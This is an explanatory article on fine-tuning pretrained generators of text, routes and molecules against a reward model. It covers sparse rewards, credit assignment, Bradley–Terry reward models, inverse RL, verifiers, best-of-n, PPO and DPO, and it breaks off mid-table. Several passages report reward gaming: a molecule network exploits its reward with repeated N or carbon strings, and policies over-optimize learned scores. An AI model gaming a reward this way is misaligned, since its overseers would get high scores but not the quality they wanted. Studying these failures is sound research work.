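# Fine-tuning pretrained sequence generators with a reward model: sparse rewards, credit assignment and diversity

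## What reward-model fine-tuning does to a pretrained sequence generator

Reward-model fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained sequence generator so that its sequences score higher on a second, learned model. The generator produces a text, a vehicle route or the written formula of a molecule one token at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it. A token is one unit from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word fragment, a choice of road or a chemical symbol. The second model, called the reward model, gives each generated sequence a numerical score, and training shifts the generator's probabilities toward sequences with high scores. During this training, the generator is called the policy. It is compared with the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning.

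Some developers replace the reward model with a verifier, an automatic check that scores an output 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one. A reward model only approximates what people prefer, so it can give a bad output a high score. A verifier is rarely wrong about what it checks, but it gives a near miss the same 0 as nonsense.

### What pretraining optimizes

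Pretraining uses a large collection of existing sequences. At each position, the generator assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training maximizes the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss.

Every term in that sum concerns a single token, so no term measures whether a summary is accurate or whether a route reaches its destination. "The museum opens at nine" and "The museum opens at ten" differ in one token out of five, and the loss treats that token like any other, even though it determines whether the sentence is true.

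With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a generator would reproduce the data distribution, including the properties of whole sequences. Real generators fall short, and *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) attributes this partly to a mismatch between pretraining and use, called exposure bias. The generator learns to predict each word from a correct prefix, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes that never occurred in the data, and the errors accumulate.

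In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. It reached 92% accuracy on held-out data, but 63% of the notes in its own melodies belonged to excessively repeated passages. A similar network for molecules wrote chemically valid formulas only 30% of the time.

Even a generator that imitates its training data better can still produce unwanted content if the data contains it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists offensive language, falsehoods and private information among the things a text generator learns from the internet.

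### A sequence as a series of decisions

The rest of the subject uses terms from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains a system on scores for its own attempts. The table applies these terms to a short drive to a hospital and to a one-sentence answer.

| Term | Meaning | Vehicle route | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Everything the next choice depends on | Origin, destination, and the roads so far: Station Road, Bridge Street | The question about opening hours, and the words so far: "The museum opens at" |
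| Action | The next token | Turn into Mill Lane | "nine" |
| Trajectory | One complete sequence | Station Road, Bridge Street, Mill Lane, Hospital Drive | "The museum opens at nine." |
| Reward | A number for each step | 0 at every turn, 1 on arrival | 0 after every word, one score at the end |
| Policy | The probability of each action in each state | The chance of taking each exit at a junction | The chance of each word coming next |

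The route column simplifies the set-up in *TrajGPT-R* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates vehicle routes through a city. Each action token is the index of an outgoing road at the current junction, so the vocabulary is very small, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step. In both cases, the next state is the current sequence with the chosen token added to the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness therefore comes from the policy.

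The reward row shows a sparse reward, which is zero at nearly every step. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) gives the strict form, in which the reward is 1 at the last step of a successful trajectory and 0 everywhere else. A learned reward model that scores only finished sequences also gives a reward only at the last step, but that reward can take any value.

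### Two difficulties with a late score

The first difficulty is exploration. If the policy never produces a successful sequence, a verifier returns only zeros, and training has no success to reinforce. The second is credit assignment, or determining which of the many tokens in a successful sequence led to its success.

Exploration quickly becomes harder as sequences get longer. Suppose a generator makes a right choice with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps, and a single wrong choice ruins the sequence. A 20-step sequence then succeeds with probability 0.9^20, about 12%. A 200-step sequence succeeds with probability 0.9^200, about 7 in 10 billion, or once in some 1.4 billion attempts on average. At 0.99 per step, the 200-step sequence succeeds about 13% of the time. The calculation is crude, since real generators can recover from a poor token, but Yang and colleagues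 describe the same exponential decline for long chains of reasoning. A terminal score can improve a policy that succeeds 13% of the time but can do almost nothing for one that succeeds 7 times in 10 billion. The usual remedy for such a low success rate is better pretraining.

Starting from random parameters would be far worse than starting from a pretrained generator, because there are so many possible sentences to search. Ranzato and colleagues put the number at W^T, where W is the vocabulary size and T is the sentence length. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and lengths of 10 to 30, that is between 10^40 and 10^120.

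Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how the outcome of training depends on the starting model. They rewarded language models for producing a specific film quotation, using only an exact-match verifier and a length penalty. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples and stayed at zero.

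These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so comparing them shows little about the effect of those probabilities. Changing a single model gives stronger evidence. After ordinary supervised training on the quotation, Qwen3-8B produced it 43% of the time, and the same RL procedure then raised this to 100%. The task is artificial, but it isolates the cause well. Clay and colleagues also found that a denser reward, with partial credit for near misses, turned some of the failures into successes. A learned reward model may help in a similar way because it can rank one failed attempt above another, but the ranking is useful only if the reward model is accurate on poor sequences as well as good ones.

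The starting model needs to put enough probability on good responses, a property called coverage in the theoretical literature. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model. Informally, this ratio is the number of samples needed to find a high reward by chance. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the running time of any algorithm in their framework must grow with this ratio, up to a ceiling set by the reward scale and the strength of regularization. Clever exploration can reduce the number of scores an algorithm has to collect, but it cannot remove the computation needed for the search.

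A model can have low cross-entropy and still have poor coverage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure coverage by how often a response drawn from the data is at least N times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. They prove that this quantity governs whether picking the best of N samples succeeds. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the average fit to the data improved throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The link between coverage and RL is less settled, and they say only that some form of coverage is thought necessary for RL.

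Credit assignment can be hard even when successes are easy to find. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) shows this with a game in which an agent starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in a third room only if it picked up the key. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 random games contain about 30 successes. Conservative Q-learning, which passes estimates of future reward backward one step at a time, succeeded 13.1% of the time after training on 1,000 random games and 13.3% after training on 10,000. Imitating only the successful games from those same sets succeeded 69.9% and 95.1% of the time, respectively. Imitation teaches the agent to pick up the key because every success includes that action, while the wandering between the key and the door varies at random.

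The number of nonzero rewards is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this by changing a sparse reward so that every step returns a nonzero number, without making the problem easier. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of a fixed-length sequence would have this effect, since it raises every trajectory's total equally. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise lists delay, the distance between an action and its reward, as a separate obstacle from sparsity.

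### The procedure and its objective

The work follows a common order, whatever the sequences represent:

1. Pretrain the generator on existing sequences.
2. Build a scorer, for example by fitting a reward model to human choices between outputs.
3. Sample sequences from the policy, score them, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring sequences more likely.
4. Limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model. This happens during the third step, usually through a penalty.
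5. Check the quality and variety of the outputs by some means other than the reward model.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this procedure to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL tuned the language model to score higher on the reward model. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 such choices were enough for people to prefer the tuned model's output 86% of the time.

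Summarization models fine-tuned with 60,000 human labels mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. They also warned that evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained it shows only that the model fits those labelers.

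The standard objective combines the third and fourth steps:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt or other context, such as a question or an origin and destination, and y is the complete sequence that the policy π generates. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over many contexts and the sequences sampled from the policy for each one.

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over sequences sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors sequences to which the reference model assigns low probability. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. This is called the "reverse" KL divergence because the policy comes first and supplies the samples.

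The log ratio for a sequence is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so small changes add up. If the policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the reference model did, the whole sequence becomes about 130 times as likely, a log ratio of 4.9 nats.

The weight β determines how heavily the objective penalizes drift relative to reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty for those 4.9 nats subtracts 0.49 units of reward from the sequence. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, so for them this is about half a standard deviation. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a β of zero removes the penalty, so that only the reward matters. Between these extremes, the ideal policy is the reference distribution with each sequence reweighted by exp(r/β).

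The penalty rewards randomness in the policy's choices, which makes the policy less likely to repeat a single output. It also keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained to score. In the story task, the penalty was also part of the definition of success, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the reference model for coherence.

The KL penalty does not stop a network from exploiting a faulty reward. In the molecule experiment, Jaques and colleagues found that their network could exploit a hand-written reward by repeating the letter N or producing a long string of carbon atoms, so they added rules against both. With those rules and the KL penalty, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average drug-likeness score, which was part of the reward, fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the network favored simple molecules.

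### Origins, and the alternative of asking for a high score

Ranzato and colleagues applied RL to pretrained text generators in 2015. The reward was a formula that measured overlap with a reference text. Jaques and colleagues later used KL control, a method from control theory, to keep the tuned network close to a fixed copy of the pretrained one. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL, which has the same optimum as the standard form with β = c. Ziegler and colleagues credited Jaques and colleagues for the constraint and replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from human judgments. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT applied this method to large language models, and Wang and colleagues have since adapted it to vehicle routes, with a reward model learned from recorded trips.

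Chen, Lu and colleagues' Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories without optimizing against a score. Before each state and action, it inserts the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come, and the model is trained by ordinary prediction of the next action. The user then specifies a high return at the start, and the model generates actions like those that accompanied high returns in the data. In the key-and-door game, it succeeded 71.8% of the time after training on 1,000 random games. The method also works when rewards arrive late. On a simulated hopping robot, moving the whole reward to the final step left its score almost unchanged (107.3 against 107.6), while conservative Q-learning's score fell from 111 to 9.

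Much of this advantage may come from imitating only good trajectories. Omori and colleagues kept the best trajectories and trained a small network to imitate them. With the reward moved to the end, this filtered imitation beat Decision Transformer on seven of nine locomotion datasets, with an average score of 78.2 against 75.4. Their explanation is that when the only reward is a final success or failure, the return-to-go just labels each trajectory good or bad, and filtering uses the same label. The key-and-door results fit this explanation, since imitating the successes came within two percentage points of Decision Transformer. But filtering needs enough good examples. With only 1% of the usual Atari data, Chen, Lu and colleagues found that imitating the top tenth scored 28.5 on Breakout, against 267.5 for Decision Transformer trained on all of that 1%.

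## Training a reward model that scores whole sequences

The choice of scorer depends mainly on what data a developer has. A developer who has people's choices between outputs can train a reward model on them directly. One who has only unrated recordings of good behavior, such as trips that drivers took, needs inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behavior. A developer with neither can generate good and bad sequences automatically as training data. For tasks with known answers, a verifier can replace the reward model or work alongside it.

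### Pairwise preferences

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model. It takes the prompt and the whole response as input, and a small added layer converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a predicted preference:

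P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model gives two sequences with equal scores the same 50% chance of being preferred. A sequence that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has a 95% chance. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) write the loss for one pair as −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the preferred response to prompt x and y_r is the rejected one. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 higher and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence.

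The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so we cannot tell from preference data whether a response that scores 4 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. This offset does not change the optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective, because it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. It is a problem when a developer uses a fixed score, such as zero, to separate good responses from bad ones.

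Preferences suit tasks in which people can recognize quality more easily than they can define it. But the reward model learns whatever predicts people's choices, including features that only correlate with quality, of which length is the best known. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces a correlation between reward and length, independent of content, from the first language models trained on human feedback to current ones.

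Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math questions. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, sometimes made the opposite error and ranked the shorter wrong answer above the padded correct one.

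Other biases concern tone. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training with such a reward model can reward a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right. Fein and colleagues also added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

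Some of these faults can be partly corrected with little computation. Fein and colleagues found the direction in the network's internal state that separates long answers from short ones and removed it before computing the score. The same operation reduced the biases against hedged answers and toward particular answer positions, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed within a percentage point of the original 70.1%. The operation failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because removing that direction also removed useful information.

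Errors also appear on sequences unlike the training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that even a small rewording produces a sequence the reward model has probably never seen, and that fine-tuning moves the policy's outputs steadily further from familiar sequences. More data of the original kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, even with unlimited data, a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the starting policy's samples. Once the policy produces different samples, a different approximation would be best, and the old one agrees with people less often.

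### Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs only recorded trajectories, from which it infers a reward that would make the recorded behavior close to optimal. The usual version assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always, which allows for variety and occasional mistakes.

A direct implementation is slow, since each candidate reward requires a full round of RL to find out what behavior it would produce. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the inner round with a method called inverse soft-Q learning. It trains a single function Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing well, where "value" includes a bonus for keeping choices random. Everything else follows from Q:

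1. The value of a state is V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum over actions.
2. The implied policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).
3. The reward for one step is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose that at a junction Q is 2 for turning left and 0 for going straight. Then V = log(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13, and the implied driver turns left 88% of the time. If the left turn leads to a junction with a value of 1.5, and γ is 0.9, the reward for the turn itself is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65, and the other 1.35 is the discounted value of the next junction.

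Training adjusts Q to maximize

J(Q) = E_demo[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The first term raises the implied reward of the steps in the demonstrations. The second holds down the value of the starting state s₀, which would otherwise rise without bound as Q grew everywhere. The function φ limits extreme rewards. A common choice is φ(z) = z − z²/(4α), where the constant α sets the strength of the limit.

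Garg and colleagues recovered rewards for a simulated hopping robot that had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, their policy scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for an earlier method that trains the reward and policy against each other. Wang and colleagues' route generator uses a reward model of this type.

The high correlation is surprising, because demonstrations alone do not determine the step rewards. Imagine a reward that pays a driver 5 points for entering Bridge Street and takes 5 points away on leaving it. Without discounting, every completed route through the street has the same total as before, so the driver has no reason to behave differently. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general result. For any function v that assigns a number to each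 state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly the observed policy π, where λ is the weight on randomness. A count of the unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n free values, one for each state. In Garg and colleagues' method, φ selects one of the many rewards that fit.

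Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, would determine the reward up to a constant. For example, drivers' routes before and after a bridge closure might be enough. Text generation has no such variation, because choosing a token always adds it to the end of the sequence.

The ambiguity is less serious when scoring whole sequences. If there is no discount and every finished sequence has a remaining value of zero, the v terms cancel along the sequence, except for a constant that depends on the prompt. The total reward is then determined up to that constant, as with pairwise preferences, and only its division among the steps remains undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the reward is also undetermined on sequences that the demonstrator never produces. This gap is harder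 to close, and fine-tuning can lead the policy to such sequences.

The same cancellation suggests that IRL may add little to ordinary training. Without a discount and with φ(z) = z, the objective for one sequence is the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) over its steps, minus V(s₀). Regrouping the terms gives the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t), which is the log-probability of the sequence. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that supervised training on token sequences is a special case of inverse soft-Q learning. A developer who uses these settings therefore gets a score for how typical a sequence is of the demonstrations, including their common mistakes.

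This score also favors short sequences. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so at an average of −1 per token, a 10-token answer scores −10 and a 20-token answer scores −20. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through supervised training, so the reward measures how much the second half of training raised the sequence's log-probability. When they changed one number in a correct solution to a wage problem, the reward fell at the wrong digit and changed little elsewhere. RL with this reward improved on supervised training across four language models, with no new data.

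### Trajectories built automatically

A developer who has no human labels can construct the pairs. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this in AutoTraj, which trains a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a search engine and a code interpreter. A trajectory here includes the reasoning, the tool calls and their results.

They started from 10,000 questions with known answers and generated two trajectories for each. Of these 20,000 trajectories, 11,587 gave a wrong answer and went straight into the low-quality group. The 8,413 correct ones received a quality score with three parts:

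- 40% for containing no words of doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck"
- 30% for being close in length to the shortest correct trajectory for that question
- 30% for avoiding repeated phrases

This added another 2,475 trajectories to the low-quality group. A larger language model rewrote each low-quality trajectory, and Gong and colleagues kept the rewrites that passed the same quality test. About half passed, which gave 7,178 pairs of an original and its rewrite. They trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

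The method takes few resources, and each pair concerns the same question, but the pairs reflect the criteria of the formula that selected them. In about a fifth of them (1,491), both answers are correct, so the preference depends largely on brevity, confidence and repetition. One model wrote all the rejected trajectories and another wrote all the preferred ones, so the reward model could also lower its loss just by recognizing which model wrote each trajectory. This is a reasonable worry because all five of Fein and colleagues' reward models showed some sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models.

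During RL, AutoTraj combines the learned score with two automatic checks:

- An output in an invalid format receives −1.
- A validly formatted output whose answer shares no words with the correct one receives 0.
- Any other output receives the word overlap between its answer and the correct one (from 0 to 1), plus 0.2 times the trajectory score if that score is positive.

A well-written trajectory with a completely wrong answer therefore gets no reward. But a partly correct answer can get a higher reward than a perfect one. For example, an overlap of 0.5 with a trajectory score of 5 gets 1.5, more than a perfect answer with a trajectory score of 0. The cutoff at zero is also somewhat arbitrary, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine where zero lies.

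Gong and colleagues removed parts of the system and compared the results on four benchmarks. Removing the trajectory reward lowered the average score from 34.95 to 28.97. Five of those six points come from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the full system scored 23.33% and the version without the reward scored 3.33%, a difference of six problems. On the other three benchmarks, the full system scored between 1 and 2 points higher. In the main comparison, the average gain across the eight benchmarks other than AIME24 was about 2 points, which is a safer estimate of the effect.

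The trajectory reward clearly changed the style of the outputs, which averaged 251 tokens with it and 531 without it. Shorter reasoning at equal or better accuracy is useful, but the quality formula also rewards it. AutoTraj's higher score on that formula (0.88 against 0.78) therefore confirms that the policy learned this preference, but is little evidence of whether the reasoning is sounder.

### When to use a verifier

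A verifier is a better choice than a reward model when it accepts nearly all correct outputs. It needs a reference answer or a test for every training prompt, and it typically errs by rejecting correct outputs in an unexpected form. Tao and colleagues measured this on 750 answers to 250 math problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. They compared rule-based checkers with a reward model trained for math, counting an answer as accepted by the reward model when its score reached a threshold.

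| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

At the higher threshold, the reward model was worse than the best checker on both measures. At the lower threshold, it accepted most of the correct answers that the checker missed, but also almost half of the wrong answers.

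Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses the verifier to divide answers into accepted and rejected groups, and the reward model to rank the answers within each group. It rescales the scores of rejected answers to between −α and α, and those of accepted answers to between 1 − β and 1 + β. When α and β are small, every accepted answer scores higher than every rejected one, which AutoTraj's sum does not guarantee. Simply blending the verifier's and reward model's signals made training unstable.

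After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, its average score on four benchmarks of the same kind was 56.4 with the reward model alone, 58.3 with the verifier alone and 62.0 with HERO. When the training problems had answers that were hard to check, the verifier alone reached only 47.4, slightly below the 48.2 from before RL, while the reward model alone reached 55.1 and HERO 56.8. A reward model ten times larger made little difference to HERO, so how the signals were combined seems to have mattered more than the size of the reward model.

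For tasks such as summarization, no verifier measures overall quality. A partial verifier can still reject outputs that break a definite rule, such as a route that jumps between unconnected roads, and the reward model can then rank the rest.

### Tests to run before fine-tuning

A high score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model will work for a particular policy. The following tests use the policy's own outputs or target a known fault:

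1. Measure agreement on fresh samples. Generate pairs from the policy about to undergo fine-tuning, have people or a trusted verifier label them, and compare the accuracy with that on held-out training data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports the two accuracies separately. For a Bradley–Terry model, also check the size of the gaps: people should prefer the higher-scored response in about 73% of pairs with a gap of 1.

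2. Set style against correctness. RM-Bench, a public benchmark that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes in detail, presents correct and incorrect responses at three levels of length and formatting. In its easy split the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard split the incorrect one does. Much lower accuracy on the hard split points to a bias toward length or formatting, and the reverse pattern suggests overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from real votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted response.

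3. Look for simple correlates of the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Compare these counts with the scores of responses to the same prompt, since some prompts legitimately need longer answers.

4. Edit responses in ways that should not affect their ranking. Pad a correct answer, add a phrase of doubt, or put a wrong suggestion in the user's question, as Fein and colleagues did. For routes or molecules, try truncated and repetitive sequences, such as the long strings of carbon atoms that Jaques and colleagues' network learned to produce.

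5. Inspect the highest scores. Draw perhaps 64 samples per prompt, take the one the reward model ranks first, and have someone judge it against a random sample. This imitates mild optimization and can expose over-scored outputs before training amplifies them.

6. Compare several reward models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the responses on which they disagree most, which directs human attention to the cases most likely to reveal an error.

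7. Check the spread of scores within each prompt. If all of the policy's responses receive nearly the same score, the reward gives training little to work with, however accurate the ranking.

A verifier needs a simpler test. Read a sample of the answers it rejects and count how many are correct.

These results describe the starting policy, so the first test should be repeated during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does this kind of monitoring with an answer key, comparing a learned judge's reward with the true correctness of all 25,600 answers in a training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not found answers that the judge systematically over-scored. If the average reward rose above accuracy and the gap kept growing, that would be a reason to stop and collect new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF*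 (2026) instead updates the reward model during training on fresh samples sorted by the reward model's own scores. This saves labeling but offers no obvious way to correct the reward model's confident errors.

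## Ways to apply the score, and how hard to optimize it

A developer can use a reward model to select the best of several finished outputs, or to train the generator to produce good outputs more often. The four main methods are best-of-n selection, fine-tuning on filtered samples, policy-gradient training with a KL penalty, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes such methods as different ways of solving the same KL-penalized problem. All of them can lead to reward overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

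### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator's weights unchanged:

1. Draw n samples for the prompt from the reference model.
2. Score each sample with the reward model.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n sampling requires n generations per request, but the developer can switch to a new reward model without retraining the generator. Even a small n has a large effect on the score. A single sample has a 10% chance of scoring in the top tenth of the generator's outputs, while the best of 16 has a chance of 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%.

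The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If a fraction u of the reference model's outputs score below a given output, best-of-n makes that output about n·u^(n−1) times as likely. The average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs is log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include repeats, as with long texts. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, for any n. They also show that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 100, so most of the improvement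 in win rate comes at small n.

A developer can compare many values of n for best-of-n sampling using one pool of samples. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) draws 256 samples per prompt and sorts them by score. If n of the 256 are chosen at random, the sample with the ith-lowest score is the highest-scoring one chosen with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each sample's true quality by this probability and adding the results gives the expected quality of best-of-n.

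### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

Filtered fine-tuning trains the generator on its own best outputs, so that it needs only one sample per request afterwards. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, used this procedure:

1. Draw 16 samples for a prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them and keep the best one.
3. Take one training step that raises the probability of the surviving sample, using the ordinary pretraining loss plus a KL term that holds the policy near the reference model.
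4. Repeat with the updated policy.

Repeating the method makes it more powerful than a single round of selection. Suppose training could reproduce the best-of-16 distribution exactly, without the KL term. Taking the best of 16 samples from this new policy would then give the best-of-256 distribution, with 32 samples per prompt instead of 256. Real training makes much less progress per round, but it can still reach outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

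Mukobi and colleagues compared their filtered fine-tuning method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on language models with 7 billion parameters. Across a range of training settings, the reward rose in 85% of the filtered fine-tuning runs but only 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. When both methods started from a model already trained to follow instructions, both beat best-of-16 on reward. Filtered fine-tuning was simpler to run but took longer. The comparison dates from 2023 and used one PPO implementation, so the failure rates may not apply to current software.

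### Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty

Filtering discards the poor samples and ignores how much better the survivor was. Policy-gradient training uses the scores of all the samples:

1. Draw several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response and subtract the KL penalty, β times its log ratio.
3. Compute each response's advantage, for example by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.
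4. Raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size.
5. Repeat with the updated policy.

PPO clips each update, which limits how quickly the policy can change. The next section explains how the update divides one score among many tokens.

The method needs fresh samples throughout training. One run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* sampled 8 responses to each of 64 prompts per step for 600 steps, a total of 307,200 responses, with β set to 0.005. The method also has many parts that can fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists reward-model fitting, sampling, credit assignment, variance control and the policy update itself. However, the policy can move much further from the reference model than is practical with best-of-n, which needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence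 of 10 nats.

### Training directly on preference pairs

DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It starts from the ideal policy for the KL-penalized objective, which is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Replacing π* with the policy π in training gives the DPO loss for one pair:

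−log σ(β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)])

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, y_c, by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The difference of 5 nats, multiplied by 0.1, implies a 62% chance of preferring y_c. An implied chance of 95% would require a difference of about 30 nats, so a small β allows the policy to move far from its starting point.

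DPO can overoptimize even though it has no explicit reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize online posts with DPO and two related losses. As the KL divergence grew, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones rose and then fell. In runs with a weak KL penalty, this win rate often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

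They attribute the decline to an under-constrained training problem. The loss compares only the two responses in each pair, so the policy can reduce it while moving probability to responses that are in no pair. IPO, an alternative loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to overoptimization.

| Method | Changes the weights | Needs fresh samples | Main drawback | Best suited to |
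|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | Yes, n for every request | Expensive to use | Trying out a reward model, or serving few requests |
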